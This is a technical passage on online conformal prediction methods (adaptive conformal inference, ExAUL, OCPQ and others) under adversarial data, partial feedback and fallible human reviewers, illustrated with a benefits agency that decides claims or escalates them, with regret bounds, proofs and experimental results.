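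Their remedy is to shrink the step over time. If the step at case $t$ is proportional to $t^{-0.6}$, for example, the cut-off converges to the correct value on stable data. On arbitrary data, the gap in the long-run miss rate is at most

$$\frac{B+\eta_1}{\eta_T\,T},$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step at case $t$ and $B$ is the largest possible misfit score. This shrinks more slowly than ACI's bound because $\eta_T$ is itself shrinking.

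The method also becomes slow to react. After 100,000 claims, a step of $t^{-0.6}$ has shrunk to 0.001. If a new law then requires the cut-off to rise by 0.1, the change takes 106 misses in a row. The agency can raise the step again when it knows a new law is coming. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version of the bound that allows for this, though the bound gets looser each time the step is raised.

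Other researchers tried to avoid choosing a step. One approach runs several copies of ACI with different steps and gives more weight to the copies that have done well recently. Strongly adaptive methods control regret over every stretch of time, not only over the whole sequence. They require the largest possible score in advance, which an operator often doesn't know.

### Which kinds of regret guarantee coverage

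Most of these methods measure regret with the *pinball loss*. For a cut-off $b$ and a misfit score $S$, the loss is $(1-\alpha)(S-b)$ when the cut-off is too low and $\alpha(b-S)$ when it is too high. With a 5% target ($\alpha = 0.05$), a cut-off that is too low incurs 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. The best fixed cut-off in hindsight is therefore the one that 95% of the scores do not exceed, so low regret seems a natural way to get 95% coverage.

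Low regret alone doesn't guarantee the target coverage. Suppose every score equals $S$ and the cut-off at case $t$ is $S + 1/\sqrt{t}$. Regret is at most $2\alpha\sqrt{T}$, which is only 10 after 10,000 cases when $\alpha = 0.05$, but the prediction sets never miss, so coverage stays at 100%.

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, discuss this example and identify a stronger kind of regret that does guarantee coverage. Let $g_t$ be the slope of the loss at the chosen cut-off $b_t$, which is $\alpha$ after a hit and $-(1-\alpha)$ after a miss. *Linearised regret* against a fixed cut-off $u$ is $\sum g_t(b_t-u)$. If $M$ is the number of misses, the slopes add up to $\alpha T - M$, which is exactly the quantity the agency wants to keep near zero. The authors also show that $-g_t b_t$ is never more than $(1-\alpha)S_t$. So if a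 method keeps linearised regret below some function $F(u)$ for every $u$, then

$$u\,(M-\alpha T) \;\le\; F(u) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t.$$

A large positive $u$ limits the excess of misses, and a large negative $u$ limits the shortfall. The result covers only average coverage, but it applies to any algorithm with such a bound, so each algorithm doesn't need its own coverage proof.

A method gets a stronger guarantee if it has no *swap regret*, which is the loss from not having replaced each cut-off, wherever the method used it, with the best alternative in hindsight. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that having no swap regret is equivalent to having the right coverage within each group of cases that share a cut-off. The schedule of full and empty sets fails this test because its full sets cover 100% of their cases and its empty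 sets cover none. The equivalence needs a mild smoothness assumption about the distribution, so it doesn't extend to arbitrary outcomes.

### A method with no step size

Liu and colleagues then build a method that needs no step size and no limit on the scores. It puts an interval around a numerical forecast, so the agency could apply it to the amount it owes a claimant and pay automatically when the interval is narrow enough. The method is based on universal portfolios, a scheme for dividing money between two assets that does nearly as well as the best fixed division in hindsight.

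The method keeps an imaginary account with a starting balance of 1. Before case $t$, it computes $\lambda_t = (N+\tfrac12)/t$, where $N$ is the number of misses so far, and sets the half-width of the interval to

$$b_t = W_{t-1}\,\frac{\lambda_t-\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where $W_{t-1}$ is the current balance. A miss multiplies the balance by $\lambda_t/\alpha$ and a hit multiplies it by $(1-\lambda_t)/(1-\alpha)$. When misses run above the target, each further miss increases the balance, so the intervals widen faster and faster. This is how the method copes with errors of any size without anyone telling it their scale.

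Whenever $\lambda_t$ is below $\alpha$, the formula gives a negative half-width and therefore an empty set, which guarantees a miss. This has the awkward effect of forcing misses on a system that has been doing better than its target, to bring it back to the target. ACI can do this too, but when its step size is small, it does so only after thousands of hits.

The table gives the proven limits, in percentage points, on the gap between the long-run miss rate and a 5% target when misfit scores lie between 0 and 1.

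| Method | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI, step 0.005 | 19 | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| ACI, step 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Decaying step, $t^{-0.6}$ | 13 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Universal portfolio | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.14 |

The portfolio method beats cautious ACI early on and loses to it later. Its bound shrinks more slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{(\log T)/T}$, but it doesn't require choosing a step size. The schedule of full and empty sets would beat every method in the table, so the table is a poor guide to which method the agency should choose.

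Liu and colleagues therefore also compare interval sizes. On ten years of American Express share prices, with a 95% target, their method covered 93.2% of days with an average interval size of 14.8, and it never missed more than four days in a row. An earlier betting method covered 92.0% with an average size of 16.9, and once missed 15 days in a row. A gradient method covered 94.8% with an average size of 16.4, but Liu and colleagues had tuned its step on the same data. Because smaller intervals cover less, it is fairer to compare sizes at equal coverage. They did this by running 50 different targets, and their method had the smallest average size at any given coverage.

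Dynamically-tuned ACI, one of the weighted combinations of ACI, covered 95.6% of days in the same test, but its intervals were infinite on at least a tenth of the days. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure, which it is for someone who needs a forecast every day. For the agency, an infinite interval is an escalation, and escalating a tenth of cases could be acceptable if reviewers can handle them.

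### How short the intervals can be

Srinivas (2025) asks in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* whether a rule can keep its intervals short on arbitrary sequences. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the benchmark is the shortest fixed interval that would have covered a fraction $1-\alpha$ of them in hindsight.

An example with a 50% target shows why this is hard. In the first half of a sequence, all outcomes lie between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, they either spread out over the whole range from 0 to 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. In hindsight, a fixed interval of length 0.01 is enough to cover half the outcomes in the first case, and one of length 0.0001 is enough in the second. During the first half, nobody can tell which will happen. A rule that covers many outcomes in the first half will have used needlessly long intervals if the outcomes then shrink, while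 a rule that waits will need very long intervals if they spread out. Any rule that covers half the outcomes must, on one of the two sequences, use intervals averaging at least 12.5 times the length of the best fixed one. More extreme numbers can make this factor as large as you like.

A rule can keep its intervals reasonably short if it may miss more often. Srinivas's algorithm keeps using one interval until that interval's past misses exceed an allowance. It then finds the shortest interval that would have stayed within the allowance, stretches it by a factor $\mu$ greater than 3, and continues. No interval is ever more than $\mu$ times as long as the benchmark, or $\mu$ times a minimum width $w$ if the benchmark is shorter than that. The number of misses is at most of the order of

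$$\frac{\log(1/w)}{\log\mu}\,(\alpha T+1).$$

With $w = 0.001$ and $\mu = 5$, the fraction is about 4.3. Leaving constants aside, an operator who aims for a 5% miss rate may therefore get about 21%. Srinivas proves that no algorithm can do much better, even if it randomises and the adversary is oblivious. Any method whose miss rate converges to α on every sequence, as ACI's does, must therefore use far longer intervals than the benchmark on some sequences. Longer intervals make the agency escalate more cases, so against a determined adversary it must give up either its 5% target or a manageable workload for its reviewers.

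When the data are exchangeable, a different setting of the same algorithm matches the benchmark's interval length, with an excess miss rate that shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log T)/T}$. But no single algorithm can be the best for both exchangeable data and arbitrary sequences. Any algorithm that keeps its intervals within a fixed factor of the benchmark's length on every sequence must miss several times as often as it should on some perfectly stable ones.

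Principato and Stoltz get around this by guaranteeing nothing about length when the data are adversarial. They treat ACI as a repeated game in which each round has two payoffs, whether the interval missed and how long it was. Their strategy comes from Blackwell approachability, a theory of when a player can force the average of several payoffs into a chosen region. Before each case, the strategy forecasts how badly the right answer will fit the model, and these forecasts are calibrated on any sequence. It then picks the shortest interval whose forecast miss rate is at most α.

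In the long run, the miss rate is at most α on any data, and the average length adapts to how unpredictable the data are. On exchangeable data, the average length is at most that of split conformal prediction. After a single lasting shift, it is the right length for the new distribution. Against an unrestricted adversary, the only guarantee is that the length won't exceed the maximum possible, which is always true. The operator doesn't need to know in advance which situation applies. But the main guarantee is about the limit, so the agency can't use it to work out how many claims it must process before it benefits.

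### Coverage at every moment

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* assumes that no adversary chooses the data, and in return gets a guarantee about individual moments. For each case, it takes the probability, given everything so far, that the set will contain the right answer, and measures how far that probability is from $1-\alpha$. It defines regret as the sum of these gaps, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out as they can in a long-run average. With $\alpha = 0.05$, each full set in the fixed schedule has a gap of 0.05 and each empty set has a gap of 0.95, so the schedule's average gap stays at 9.5 percentage points.

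The paper's algorithm, DriftOCP, sets its cut-off from recent scores and keeps it for a round of cases. Each round is three times as long as the one before. After every case, the algorithm checks whether any stretch of cases ending with that one has had too many or too few misses to be due to chance. If so, it treats the distribution as changed and starts again with short rounds.

If the distribution changes abruptly $N$ times, the total regret is of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, up to logarithmic factors. With four new laws in a million claims, the average gap is about 0.2 percentage points, ignoring constants. If the distribution drifts gradually and $K$ is the total drift in the scores, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The paper also proves that no method that sets its cut-off from past scores can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

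These results require the claims to be independent, which rules out advisers who learn from earlier decisions. In this version, the operator must also have trained the score on separate data. A second version lets the model keep learning while in use, provided its training is stable.

The theorem's constants also make DriftOCP slow to react. At the theorem's alarm level, a round that started around the 10,000th claim would not trigger a restart until about 6,750 claims in a row had missed. ACI with $\gamma = 0.005$, starting from a level of 0.05, would be escalating everything after 11 misses in a row. An operator who wants to use DriftOCP would need a much lower alarm level, chosen by simulation, and would lose the theorem's exact guarantee. Liu's guard can be added to DriftOCP, as it can to any rule for setting the cut-off, and would keep total misses within the quota even if the claims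 were not independent.

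## Learning the threshold when outcomes are only partly seen

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) requires feedback after each case on whether the prediction set contained the right answer. If the benefits agency learns the right answer only for escalated claims, its threshold also determines which data it can use to adjust that threshold.

Feedback can be partial in other ways. A chatbot's users can rate the answers they get, but not the ones it declined to give. If a system offers a short list of options, the operator may learn the right one only when it is on the list.

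### When users rate only the answers they receive

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a system that gets a rating for every question it answers and no feedback on those it declines. The paper's method, ExAUL, is designed to hold selective risk at α.

ExAUL treats each candidate threshold as one arm of a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player picks one arm per round and sees only that arm's payoff. The operator fixes a grid of $H$ thresholds from 0 (always act) to 1 (always escalate). For each case, ExAUL draws a threshold at random, favouring those with low estimated losses so far, and acts if the confidence score reaches it. The adversary can be adaptive, as long as it can't predict the current draw.

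The loss for each case is

$$\frac{a+\lambda d}{1+\lambda},$$

where $a$ is 1 for an escalation and 0 for a decision, and $d$ is 0 for a right decision, 1 for a wrong one and α for an escalation. The weight λ sets how much errors matter compared with escalations. Lee and colleagues use $\lambda=\sqrt{T}$ for a stream of $T$ cases. With 10,000 claims and a 5% target, a right decision costs 0, an escalation 0.059 and a wrong decision 0.990.

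ExAUL learns about many thresholds from each case, while an ordinary bandit method would learn about only one. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. Suppose a claim scores 0.8 and the system decides it. Every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same decision, so one rating gives the loss for all of them. If the system escalates the claim instead, every threshold above 0.8 would have done so too. After an escalation, nobody learns whether the system would have been right.

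ExAUL corrects for these gaps by dividing each observed loss by the total probability of the thresholds on the same side of the score as the one it drew, plus a small constant that stops the estimates from becoming huge. If only 10% of the probability is on thresholds that would decide a doubtful claim, the loss from a wrong decision on that claim is multiplied by about nine. ExAUL then lowers each threshold's weight exponentially in its estimated loss.

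Unlocking makes the regret bound much tighter. With 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 cases, regret with unlocking is at most about 2,070 with 95% probability. Without unlocking, the leading term of the bound is over 40,000, which is useless because the loss on each case is at most 1 and regret therefore can't exceed 30,000.

### From regret to selective risk

Let $N$ be the number of decisions and let $V$ be the number of wrong decisions minus $\alpha N$, so that $V$ counts errors beyond the allowance. The proof compares ExAUL with the threshold that always escalates. Leaving out the common factor $1/(1+\lambda)$, that threshold has a total loss of $T+\lambda\alpha T$, and ExAUL has a total loss of $(T-N)+\lambda(V+\alpha T)$. The regret $R$ is at least as large as the gap to any fixed threshold, so $(1+\lambda)R \ge \lambda V - N$, and therefore

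$$V \;\le\; \frac{N}{\lambda} + \Bigl(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\Bigr)R.$$

With $\lambda=\sqrt T$ and regret of order $\sqrt T$, the excess $V$ is also of order $\sqrt T$. The argument works for any bandit method and any sequence of cases.

Selective risk exceeds α by $V/N$, so the bound is useful only if the system acts often. Over 30,000 claims, which the agency handles in three months, the bound limits $V$ to about 7.5% of all claims. If the system decides 60% of them, its selective risk could still be 17%, which is worse than the 12% it would have with no threshold. After a million claims, which would take the agency more than eight years, the bound limits selective risk to 7.1% at the same acting rate, but still only to 17% if the system decides 10% of claims.

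A system can also keep $V$ small by not acting. If it escalates everything, $V=0$. Alternatively, the agency could raise its threshold by 0.0475 after each wrong decision, lower it by 0.0025 after each right one, and leave it unchanged after escalations. By the same arithmetic as for ACI, $V$ would never exceed 21 on any sequence, and the rule would need no randomness. But once the threshold passed the highest possible score, the system would escalate every later claim.

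With $\lambda=\sqrt T$, ExAUL's regret bound does little to prevent this, even though the loss also counts escalations. The bound allows ExAUL up to $(1+\lambda)R$ more escalations than a fixed threshold that ends up with the same $V$, which is about 360,000 in a stream of 30,000 claims. A longer stream doesn't help, because this limit grows at least in proportion to $T$.

There is an indirect guarantee if some threshold stays well below the target. Suppose the agency's monthly claims fall into three bands by confidence:

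| Claims | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 30% | 900 |

Deciding only the top band gives 100 errors where the promise allows 250, so $V$ is −150 a month. In the long run, ExAUL's $V$ must be nearly as low, which is possible only if it decides claims. After a million claims, this argument guarantees an acting rate of about 7%, compared with 50% for the fixed threshold.

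In the same example, ExAUL aims for a stricter threshold than the agency needs. The agency could decide the top two bands and still keep its promise, with 300 errors in 7,000 decisions, a selective risk of 4.3%. But ExAUL's loss favours deciding a band only if that band's own error rate is below $\alpha+1/\lambda$, which is 6% when λ is 100. ExAUL would therefore send reviewers 2,000 more claims a month than the promise requires. To include the middle band, λ would have to be below 20, and the term $N/\lambda$ would then add more than five percentage points to the limit on selective risk.

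In one experiment, Lee and colleagues applied ExAUL to individual statements in long answers, with a target selective risk of 30%. ExAUL kept 32% of the statements at a selective risk of 25%. A version that saw every outcome kept 26% at a risk of 21%. The fuller feedback moved the risk further below the target, as you would expect if the loss itself is too cautious.

### How ExAUL did in tests

The November 2026 revision of the paper tests ExAUL with GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. The confidence score measured how well an answer agreed with five others that the model gave to the same question. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, supplied the ratings, and it agreed with human raters about 92% of the time. These are the selective risks on 30,000 real search queries with a target of 20%:

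| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Bandit without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Same loss, every outcome known | 16.6% | 17.2% |

ExAUL did far better here than its bound requires. When Lee and colleagues flipped 10% of the ratings at random, its selective risk exceeded the target by less than one percentage point. With 20% flipped, the excess reached 2.9 points in the worst case.

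ExAUL's results under shift were mixed. Lee and colleagues built streams of 60,000 questions that began with easier trivia and then switched to search queries, with a target selective risk of 10%. GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.2% when search queries made up a fifth of the stream and 11.1% when they made up four fifths. With the same proportions but the two kinds mixed throughout, so that there was no shift, the risk was 7.0% and 13.8%. Across these streams, the risk was roughly 16–21% on search queries and 5–7% on trivia, so whether ExAUL met the target depended mostly on the proportion of each.

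In another test, GPT-5.4-mini acted as an adversary. It saw which questions the system had answered and chose the next ones to cause as many failures as possible. It began with hard questions, which made ExAUL abstain more, and then mixed in easy questions on which the system was underconfident. ExAUL kept selective risk under its 20% target over 15,000 questions. This adversary knew neither the algorithm nor the confidence score, so it was much weaker than the one in the theorem. In simulated conversations, where the target was 10%, selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% for a system that always answered.

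The clearest failure came from tied scores. On search queries, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with equal scores, so for targets below 14.8%, ExAUL moved towards abstaining on everything. The few answers it did give had a selective risk above the target, even though the excess $V$ stayed small throughout, consistent with the theorem.

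ExAUL also needs a rating for every answer it gives. At the agency, people whose claims the system wrongly refused might appeal, but people it wrongly paid mostly won't report the error. Treating silence as approval would make the system look more accurate than it is. The agency could audit every decided claim. Because each claim has only two possible answers, the agency could then also run ACI, which controls errors per claim received and doesn't need random thresholds. ExAUL's advantage over ACI is that it targets selective risk directly.

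### When only an escalation reveals the answer

More often, the agency learns the right answer only for claims that reach a reviewer. Suppose the system decides the 6,000 claims a month it is confident about and gets 3% of them wrong, until a new form raises the error rate to 30%. If the escalated claims haven't changed, the reviewers' results look the same as before, so a rule that learns only from those results can't respond, whatever its update formula.

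The agency therefore has to escalate some claims that the system is confident about. If it sent 5% of them to reviewers, it would check 300 a month and expect to find 9 errors before the change and 90 after it. The agency has to choose these claims at random, because if it escalated every twentieth claim, an adversary who knew the schedule could put all the errors in the claims between.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, turn this into a method called OCPQ, for online conformal prediction with queries. They have in mind settings such as safety monitoring for language models, where a cheap monitor reads every prompt and passes a few to a person or a stronger model. OCPQ works as follows:

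1. With probability $\varepsilon$, it makes a query, which means escalating the case whatever its score and learning the right answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a threshold $m$ at random and outputs every answer whose probability is within $m$ of the top answer's. It gets no feedback.
3. After a query, it updates its estimate of how well each threshold has done.

A threshold of 0 produces a set with only the top answer (barring ties), and a threshold of 1 produces a set with every possible answer. If the set contains the right answer, the threshold's reward is $1-m(1-\beta)$, where the operator chooses β, which is roughly the desired coverage. The reward is 0 if the set misses the right answer, and also 0 for a query.

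OCPQ never sees the reward for a set that it actually output. But a query reveals what every threshold would have earned on that case, so it can estimate totals from the queries alone. For a threshold with reward $r$, it adds $1-(1-r)/\varepsilon$ after a query and 1 after any other case. The average addition is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1+\varepsilon\Bigl(1-\frac{1-r}{\varepsilon}\Bigr)=r,$$

so the estimate is unbiased. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a query on which a threshold would have missed lowers its total by 19. Between queries all totals rise by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities of the thresholds unchanged.

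The coverage proof again compares the method with always returning the full set, which can't miss the right answer. The full set earns $\beta$ on every case, so the best fixed threshold earns at least $\beta T$ over $T$ cases. If regret is $R$, OCPQ earns at least $\beta T-R$. On each case, it earns at most 1 if its set contains the right answer and nothing otherwise, so its sets must contain the right answer in at least $\beta T-R$ cases.

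For a grid of $M$ thresholds and a learning rate η, Skalse and colleagues bound expected regret by

$$\frac{\ln M}{\eta}+\varepsilon T+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}T.$$

The middle term is the cost of the queries, and the last term reflects the noise in the estimates, which grows as queries become rarer. With $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$ and $\eta=T^{-2/3}\sqrt{\ln M}$, the total is $T^{2/3}(2\sqrt{\ln M}+1)$. Dividing by $T$ gives the largest expected shortfall of coverage below β. For 100 thresholds:

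| Cases | Share queried | Largest expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 25 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 5 points |

These shortfalls are averages over OCPQ's random choices. To be 95% sure about a single run of a million cases, the operator has to allow for about 14 points.

Skalse and colleagues count every query as a miss, which is too harsh for the agency because a reviewer settles those claims. If queries don't count as misses, the shortfalls become 20 and 4.3 points. Even then, with β at 95%, the system could miss on 9.3% of a million claims. If it decided 60% of the claims, all those misses would be among its decisions, for a selective risk of 15.5%. Skalse and colleagues write that their bound also controls "selective coverage", but they count every set the system outputs, including sets that contain every possible answer, and the agency sends those claims to reviewers.

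### Why cleverer queries don't improve the worst case

Skalse and colleagues prove that the agency can't improve the worst-case guarantee on regret or coverage by querying some claims with higher probability than others. This includes querying more often when the file looks unusual or when recent queries have turned up errors, which might seem less wasteful than using the same probability for every claim.

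When only queries give information and every query earns nothing, no method can make worst-case regret grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$, except in the trivial case where β is 1. This lower bound also applies to methods that vary their query rate with past results. Looking at the file doesn't help if the adversary makes all the files look alike. ExAUL can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret because its ordinary decisions also produce feedback.

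Real claims aren't the worst case, so the agency may still benefit from querying some kinds of claim more often. It would need to keep the query probability above zero for every claim and use the actual probability in place of ε in the estimate. This correction would also let it use reviewers' answers on claims whose sets contain both options, which OCPQ doesn't use. Without the correction, adding those answers would give doubtful claims too much influence. The agency should therefore record, for each claim, the probability that the rule would send it to a reviewer.

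The guarantee holds only against an oblivious adversary, although that adversary may know the model, the algorithm and the target. It doesn't cover advisers who adapt their claims to the system's past decisions.

### OCPQ in practice

Choosing β is harder than it appears from the theorem. Suppose β is 95% and a threshold of 0.6 gives sets that contain the right answer for 97% of the agency's claims. This coverage exceeds the target, but the threshold earns only $0.97\times(1-0.6\times0.05)$, or 0.941 per claim. The full set earns 0.95, so OCPQ would learn to send everything to reviewers. In image-recognition tests, Skalse and colleagues found that the best threshold was either 0 or 1 for many values of β.

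They also offer an adaptive version, which restarts at intervals and lowers β if the queries suggest that past coverage was above target. In tests where the images differed from the training data, this version's coverage was closer to the target and its sets were smaller. Coverage with both versions stayed above the proven bound.

In the safety monitoring test, a small language model sorted prompts into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. Skalse and colleagues trained it only on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on such prompts to 59% on prompts reworded to evade a safeguard. OCPQ needed larger sets to reach the same coverage on the reworded prompts, but its coverage stayed well above its bound while it queried about 5% of them. ACI, which saw the right answer every time, produced slightly smaller sets at similar coverage. The reworded prompts were a fixed collection,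 so the test doesn't show what would happen if attackers adapted to the monitor.

### When the answer appears only if the set contained it

Suppose a system suggests a few teams to handle each customer message, and a clerk picks the right one or marks the list as wrong. The operator learns the right answer only when the list contains it, which researchers call semi-bandit feedback. When it does, the operator can work out how every threshold would have done. Otherwise, the operator knows only that any stricter threshold would also have missed the right team, because it would have given a shorter list.

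*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) uses this in a bandit method called OCP-Unlock+. Yang, Kim and Park state that, with high probability against an adaptive adversary, the miss rate exceeds α by at most a term of order $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$ plus a remainder, where $K$ is the number of thresholds.

The proof has a gap. Part of the remainder equals the miss rate minus α by its own definition, so that quantity cancels from both sides and the inequality doesn't limit the miss rate. The rest of the algebra does give a limit. Apart from a term that vanishes as $T$ grows, the miss rate is at most

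$$\frac{R/T}{(1-\alpha)(1-2\alpha)}.$$

As regret per case shrinks, this pushes the miss rate towards zero instead of α, so the sets are larger than the target requires. It also takes many cases to become useful. With 100 thresholds, the largest known term alone still allows a miss rate of 9% after a million cases.

In tests over 50,000 cases, the method's miss rate came close to its 15% target on photographs. On aircraft-noise measurements, its miss rate was below the 10% target, and its intervals were wider than those of a method that received every answer.

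An operator who only wants long-run coverage can use the cut-off update of Angelopoulos and colleagues instead of a bandit algorithm. As Yang and colleagues note, the update requires only knowing whether the list missed, which the clerk's response always shows. With a fixed step, the gap between average coverage and the target shrinks like $1/T$.

The table lists the methods by the feedback they need. The rates leave out constants.

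| What the operator sees | Method | Adversary allowed | Rate | What must be random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rating for every answer given | ExAUL | Adaptive | $\sqrt{\ln H/T}$ for excess errors per case; divide by the acting rate for selective risk | The threshold for each case |
| The right answer, only after a query | OCPQ | Oblivious | $\sqrt{\ln M}\,/\,T^{1/3}$ for the coverage shortfall | Which cases to query, and the threshold for the rest |
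| The right answer, only if the set contained it | OCP-Unlock+ | Adaptive | $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$ for the miss rate, using the corrected argument | The threshold for each case |
| Whether each set missed | Cut-off update with a fixed step | Adaptive | $1/T$ for the gap between the miss rate and α | Nothing |

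## Reviewers who make mistakes and have limited time

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) counts every escalated claim as a success. But a reviewer then has to pick one of the two possible answers, and may pick the wrong one or have no time to look at the claim.

### The combined error rate

Let $a$ be the acting rate, σ the selective risk and $h$ the reviewers' error rate on escalated claims. The share of all claims that end in a wrong decision is

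$$a\sigma+(1-a)h.$$

Suppose the benefits agency's system decides 7,000 of 10,000 claims with a 5% error rate, and reviewers get 8% of the other 3,000 wrong. The system then makes 350 wrong decisions and reviewers make 240, so 5.9% of all claims are decided wrongly. The agency has kept its promise about the system, but a claimant who doesn't know who will decide faces a risk above 5%. To bring the overall error rate to 5% at the same acting rate, the agency would have to cut selective risk to about 3.7%.

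The agency has to measure $h$ on escalated claims, which are probably harder than average. If reviewers would err on 4% of the claims the system decides and 17% of the claims it escalates, their error rate on a random sample is about 8%, but the total error rate is 8.6%.

Escalating more claims can also make the total worse. In the earlier example with three confidence bands, the system errs on 2% of the top 5,000 claims, 10% of the next 2,000 and 30% of the last 3,000. If reviewers err on 8% of claims in every band, the totals are:

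| Claims the system decides | System errors | Reviewer errors | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200 | 0 | 12% |
| Top two bands | 300 | 240 | 5.4% |
| Top band | 100 | 400 | 5.0% |
| None | 0 | 800 | 8% |

No threshold gets the total below 5.0%, and sending everything to people is worse than using either of the middle thresholds.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let $q$ be the chance that the system's answer to a claim is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision and $c$ the cost of a review. Acting costs $(1-q)L$ on average, and escalating costs $c+hL$. Escalation therefore pays when

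$$q < 1-h-\frac{c}{L}.$$

If a wrong decision costs the agency $500 and a review costs $20, escalating a claim is cheaper than acting on it when the system's confidence is below 96% with perfect reviewers, or below 88% with reviewers who err 8% of the time. Claims in the middle band, where the system is right 90% of the time, fall between these thresholds. Acting on one costs $50 on average, while escalating it to reviewers with the 8% error rate costs $60.

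*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) instead calculates a break-even price for reviews by dividing the total saving from avoided errors by the number of escalated cases. It also gives a formula for the cost of escalating to a fallible reviewer, which allows wrongly granting and wrongly refusing to have different costs. But the break-even price assumes that reviewers are perfect, so the agency must subtract the average cost of a reviewer's errors from it, which is $40 here.

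Averaging the savings across bands can also make too many reviews seem worthwhile. If the agency escalates the bottom two bands, it avoids 1,100 system errors with 5,000 reviews. This saves an average of $110 per review, or $70 after the correction. That is more than the $20 cost of a review, but the agency still loses $10 on every claim in the middle band. It should therefore apply the break-even test to each band separately.

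### How people decide escalated cases

The formulas treat $h$ as a fixed number, but people may decide differently when they know an AI system has declined a case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. They had no AI for the first three patients. For the last six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while for the other group the system hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

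For the conditions where the AI's predictions were wrong or hidden, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell to 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the loss, but clinicians who knew the AI had abstained left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI. This effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

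Escalation could still have been worthwhile with a 38% error rate, since only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. But Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and no real confidence score separates right from wrong so well. Every clinician also did the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness might explain some of the change. Even so, the agency can't safely take $h$ from reviewers' records from before it introduced the system.

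*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied fact-checking and found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation, which supports the basic act-or-escalate design. The finding about effort also suggests that the agency should hide the system's confidence from reviewers when it audits confident claims at random.

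### ACI with a fallback that can miss

Suppose the agency runs ACI with a 5% target and counts a miss whenever the final decision is wrong, whether the system or a reviewer made it. In the three-band example, no threshold has a total error rate below 5%, so on average the level never rises, and eventually it falls below zero. The system then escalates everything. Reviewers get 8% of the claims wrong, so with a step size of 0.005 the level keeps falling by an average of 0.00015 per claim, or 1.5 a month. The long-run error rate is 8%, compared with 5.4% if the system had kept deciding the top two bands.

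ACI escalates more after errors, which raises the error rate when reviewers err more often than the system on the extra claims. Loosening the target to 6% doesn't remove the problem. Both middle thresholds would meet that target, but an unlucky run of errors could still push the level below zero, where an 8% error rate would keep it falling.

The proof fails because it needs a fallback that never misses to stop the level from falling indefinitely. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, face the same problem in forecasting. Their method predicts an outcome for one unit, such as a Japanese share, using outcomes already known for similar units, such as American shares. When ACI would give an infinite interval, the method uses the largest misfit score among the similar units, so the interval stays finite but can miss. They recover long-run coverage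 by adding a feasibility condition on the data from the similar units and assuming that chance alone determines which outcomes become known. For the agency, a comparable condition would be that reviewers err on fewer than 5% of claims when every claim is sent to them.

The agency can restore the original theorem by counting only the system's misses, but then the guarantee doesn't cover reviewers' errors. If the system decides 60% of claims, its errors can make up 5% of all claims and reviewers' errors another 3.2%, for a total of 8.2%.

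### Reviewers' answers as noisy feedback

Reviewers also supply the answers the system learns from. Suppose they audit 300 randomly chosen claims from a group on which the system's true error rate is 3%. If they misjudge 8% of these claims, independently of the system, they will report about 32 system errors, of which only 8 are real, and the estimated error rate will be 10.5%.

For ordinary split conformal prediction, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that noisy answers usually leave coverage intact unless someone has designed the noise to do harm. The usual effect is larger sets than necessary, and ACI has the same tendency. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, assume that a share ν of the recorded answers are random picks from $k$ possible answers. They show that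 the long-run miss rate then differs from α by a persistent gap. It falls below α by

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left((1-\alpha)-\frac{\text{average set size}}{k}\right).$$

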